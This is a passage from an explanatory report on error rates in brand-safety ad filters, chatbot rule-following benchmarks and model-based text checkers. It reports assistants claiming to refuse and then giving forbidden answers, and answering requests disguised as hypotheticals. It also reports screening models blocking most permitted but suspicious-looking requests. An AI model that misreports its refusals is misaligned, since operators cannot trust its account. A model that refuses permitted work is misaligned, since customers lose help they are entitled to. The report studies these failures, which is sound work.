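If two services applied the same standard, one of them would be wrong whenever they disagreed about an article, so their error rates would add up to at least 23%. But IAS checks 29 categories of content, DoubleVerify 17 and Oracle 10, so some of the disagreement comes from different standards. The researchers also counted an article as unsafe for IAS if any category was above the lowest risk level, and few advertisers would avoid all 29.

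A fairer test compares the services only on categories they share, such as crime or terrorism. When at least one service flagged an article for a shared category, they disagreed 63% of the time. IAS and Oracle disagreed in 141 such cases, with only Oracle flagging the article in 75 and only IAS in 66, so a difference in strictness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Some mistakes were obvious, such as IAS rating an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs and DoubleVerify not flagging a report of nine deaths for death or injury.

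The audit measures disagreement and not error, so it gives no rate of wrong blocks or wrong passes for any advertiser.

### Advertisements that ran anyway

Evidence that the filters wrongly pass pages comes mostly from Adalytics, a firm that studies where online advertisements appear. A multinational company's head of media asked the firm to review placements that suppliers had described as 100% safe for the brand. In *“AI” brand safety technology*, Adalytics reports finding advertisements from Microsoft, Ikea, Disney and many others on user-written wiki pages whose titles were racial slurs or descriptions of sex acts. Marketers from several large brands reviewed some of the pages and considered them unsuitable. This is one of the few studies here that include the judgment of the people whose standards the filters are meant to apply.

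Many of the advertisements carried code from IAS or DoubleVerify. That code might have served another purpose, such as detecting fraud, but AdExchanger's *Adalytics report challenges verifiers and pubs that claim 100 brand safe media* says that the source code of some pages showed that IAS had rated them safe. According to Digiday, the Adalytics report also included Washington Post and Reuters pages that were rated medium or high risk although they contained no such content.

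DoubleVerify disputed the findings in *Upholding Accuracy* (2024), saying that Adalytics had misrepresented DoubleVerify's classifications and lacked the information needed to judge them. Adalytics makes no claim about how common such placements are. Because it searched specifically for bad pages, its findings show that the filters can fail badly but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In another investigation, *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website*, advertisers told Adalytics that their suppliers had rated every measured ad on an image-sharing site as safe, although some had run beside explicit pictures. Digiday asked DoubleVerify and IAS whether their services analysed individual pages, and neither answered directly.

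### Assistants that answer what they should refuse

A company that puts an assistant on its website usually lists which subjects the assistant may and may not discuss. The assistant wrongly blocks a request if it refuses one the company permits, and wrongly passes a request if it answers one the company forbids. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with 5,920 requests to assistants for eight invented companies. Some of the rules guard against harm, such as a clinic's ban on diagnoses, while others are closer to preference, such as a carmaker's ban on mentioning rival brands. Some of the researchers work for BMW or AIM Intelligence.

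Some requests were routine. Others were permitted but looked forbidden, such as a message describing a heart attack and asking which hospital entrance the ambulance should use. The rest were forbidden but disguised, for instance as hypothetical questions. In a second test, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap model, screened every request first and blocked those it classified as forbidden. The next table shows the share of requests that each assistant handled wrongly.

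| Assistant | Permitted, routine | Permitted, looks forbidden | Forbidden, routine | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 87.0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5 with screening | 5.3% | 62.8% | 3.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 7.2% | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with screening | 6.7% | 63.2% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 7.6% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with screening | 5.9% | 62.4% | 3.2% | 40.8% |

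Without screening, the assistants almost never turned away a routine customer but answered most forbidden requests. Screening blocked nearly all the routine forbidden requests, but also most of the permitted requests that looked suspicious. Telling the assistants more firmly to refuse made almost no difference.

The failure rates for forbidden requests are probably too high, because the researchers counted a reply as correct only if the assistant refused to answer. If a customer asks how the carmaker's SUV compares with a rival's and the assistant talks only about its own SUV, it has obeyed the rule but would probably fail the test. Many companies would prefer that reply to a refusal. But the assistants did also break rules. When the commercial models failed on disguised requests, they most often said they were refusing and then gave the forbidden answer. All the models date from 2025 or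 earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

The test also contained more forbidden requests than permitted ones, but real customers presumably ask mostly about permitted subjects. Suppose 500 of 10,000 routine requests are forbidden. GPT-5 with screening would stop about 483 of them and wrongly stop about 503 of the 9,500 permitted ones. About half its refusals would be mistakes, much like the rejected letters.

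Training may fix some of this. The researchers trained a model on the rules and requests of seven of the companies and tested it on the eighth, a telecoms company. Its score on disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on permitted ones.

### Several rules in one request

Newer models seem much better at following one rule at a time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, wrote rules for 30 invented companies, then wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules. For example, a company might allow descriptions of its products but forbid personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes might ask which of its lunches to choose. The assistant should describe the lunches without giving medical advice, so both a full answer and a flat refusal are wrong.

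Five models made mistakes 2.4% to 4.2% of the time when they faced each rule separately, and 15.9% to 49.3% of the time when they faced the same rules together. This increase is far larger than small errors adding up would produce, since a model with an independent 3% chance of breaking each of three rules would fail about 9% of the time. Requests involving several rules that didn't affect one another produced errors only 1.3% of the time, so the difficulty lay in reconciling conflicting rules.

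The 3% for single rules is far below the 73% to 87% for routine forbidden requests in the table above, but the tests differed. The single-rule test used newer models and included many permitted requests, and an assistant could succeed without refusing if it left out what the rule prohibited. The model that graded the answers also missed 30% of the errors that humans found.

The study also includes rare data from real customers. People labelled 1,000 customer exchanges with one unnamed company's chatbots and found that 17.4% of the replies were wrong. The rate was 2.2% when no clear rule applied, 9.4% when one did and 29.0% when several did. These figures combine both kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether the chatbots were too strict or too lenient. Three of the seven researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company.

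A house style guide also contains rules that conflict. "Be warm" and "be brief" are easy to follow separately, but a reply to a grieving contributor has to satisfy both.

### Models that check text against the rules

To test how reliable their grading was, the same researchers had people label 200 of the chatbot replies (85 correct, 115 wrong) and compared several models' grades with those labels. This is the closest published test to a checker that decides whether finished text meets a company's rules.

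| Checker | Agreement with humans | Correct replies wrongly flagged | Wrong replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 44.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.0% | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5% | 4.7% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 2.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given all the company's rules | 56.5% | 2.4% | 73.9% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the humans almost equally often, so a company comparing them on agreement alone would miss that they made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught every wrong reply but also flagged nearly half of the correct ones, while Gemini 3 Flash rarely flagged a correct reply but missed almost a third of the wrong ones.

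If only 5% of replies were wrong, as in the letters example, about one in ten of GPT-5.5's flags would be right, compared with about six in ten of Claude's. Claude's figure is uncertain because it depends on just two wrongly flagged replies.

For each reply, the first five checkers had a short list of what it should include and avoid. The last checker had to work this out from the company's full set of rules, and it missed nearly three quarters of the wrong replies. This is some evidence for breaking a guide into narrower questions, as suggested in the fourth section.

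These rules cover what a reply says, not how it sounds, so the test is only indirect evidence about style checkers. No independent error rates seem to exist for tools that check house style or brand voice. The closest figures come from companies that tested their own systems. For example, Capital One's checker for marketing emails, described in the fourth section, wrongly flagged about 41% of compliant examples.

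### The error rates side by side

The next table lists the main results, with the Bluesky test from the fourth section for comparison. "Tricky" requests are either permitted but look forbidden, or forbidden but disguised to look permitted.

| Task | Who defined the right answer | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, safe news articles | CHEQ's study | 57% | Not measured |
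| Keyword list, Reuters news pages | IAS's own filter | 54% | Not measured |
| Keyword list, Reuters lifestyle pages | IAS's own filter | 4.3% | Not measured |
| Keyword list, VICE pages | Oracle's filter | 93% of blocked pages | Not measured |
| Machine-learning filters, news articles | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reddit bots | The last moderator to act | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, random Bluesky posts | Researchers using Bluesky's rules | 1.5% | 33% |
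| Seven assistants, routine requests | GPT-5-mini applying invented rules | 0.2–2.5% | 60–87% |
| Seven assistants, tricky requests | GPT-5-mini applying invented rules | 3–20% | 80–97% |
| GPT-5 with screening, tricky requests | GPT-5-mini applying invented rules | 63% | 46% |
| Five models checking chatbot replies | Human labellers | 2–45% | 0–30% |
| One company's real chatbots | Human labellers | 17.4% for both errors together | Not reported separately |

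These rows can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The VICE figure is a share of blocked pages, while the other keyword figures are shares of safe pages. Some researchers sampled ordinary material, and others wrote requests designed to cause mistakes. In one row, an error means disagreement with a person, and in another it means disagreement with a competitor's software. Even for one system, the rate depends on the material. The same kind of keyword list blocked 54% of suitable Reuters news pages and 4.3% of suitable lifestyle pages.

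The direction of the errors is easier to compare. Keyword filters tend to block too much, because a word like "shot" appears in far more harmless sentences than harmful ones. They also miss anything that avoids the listed words, but none of these studies counted how often. Assistants with a list of rules in their instructions tend to pass too much, perhaps because their training rewards helpful answers. Adding a screening model that uses little compute in front of an assistant tends to block too many permitted requests that look suspicious.

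Models that check finished text don't consistently err toward strictness or leniency. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the same replies with the same instructions, and one was far too strict while the other was too lenient. A magazine that switches its checker from one model to another could therefore start rejecting good letters or printing bad ones, even if its guide stays the same. After every switch, the editor should again judge a sample of both accepted and rejected letters.
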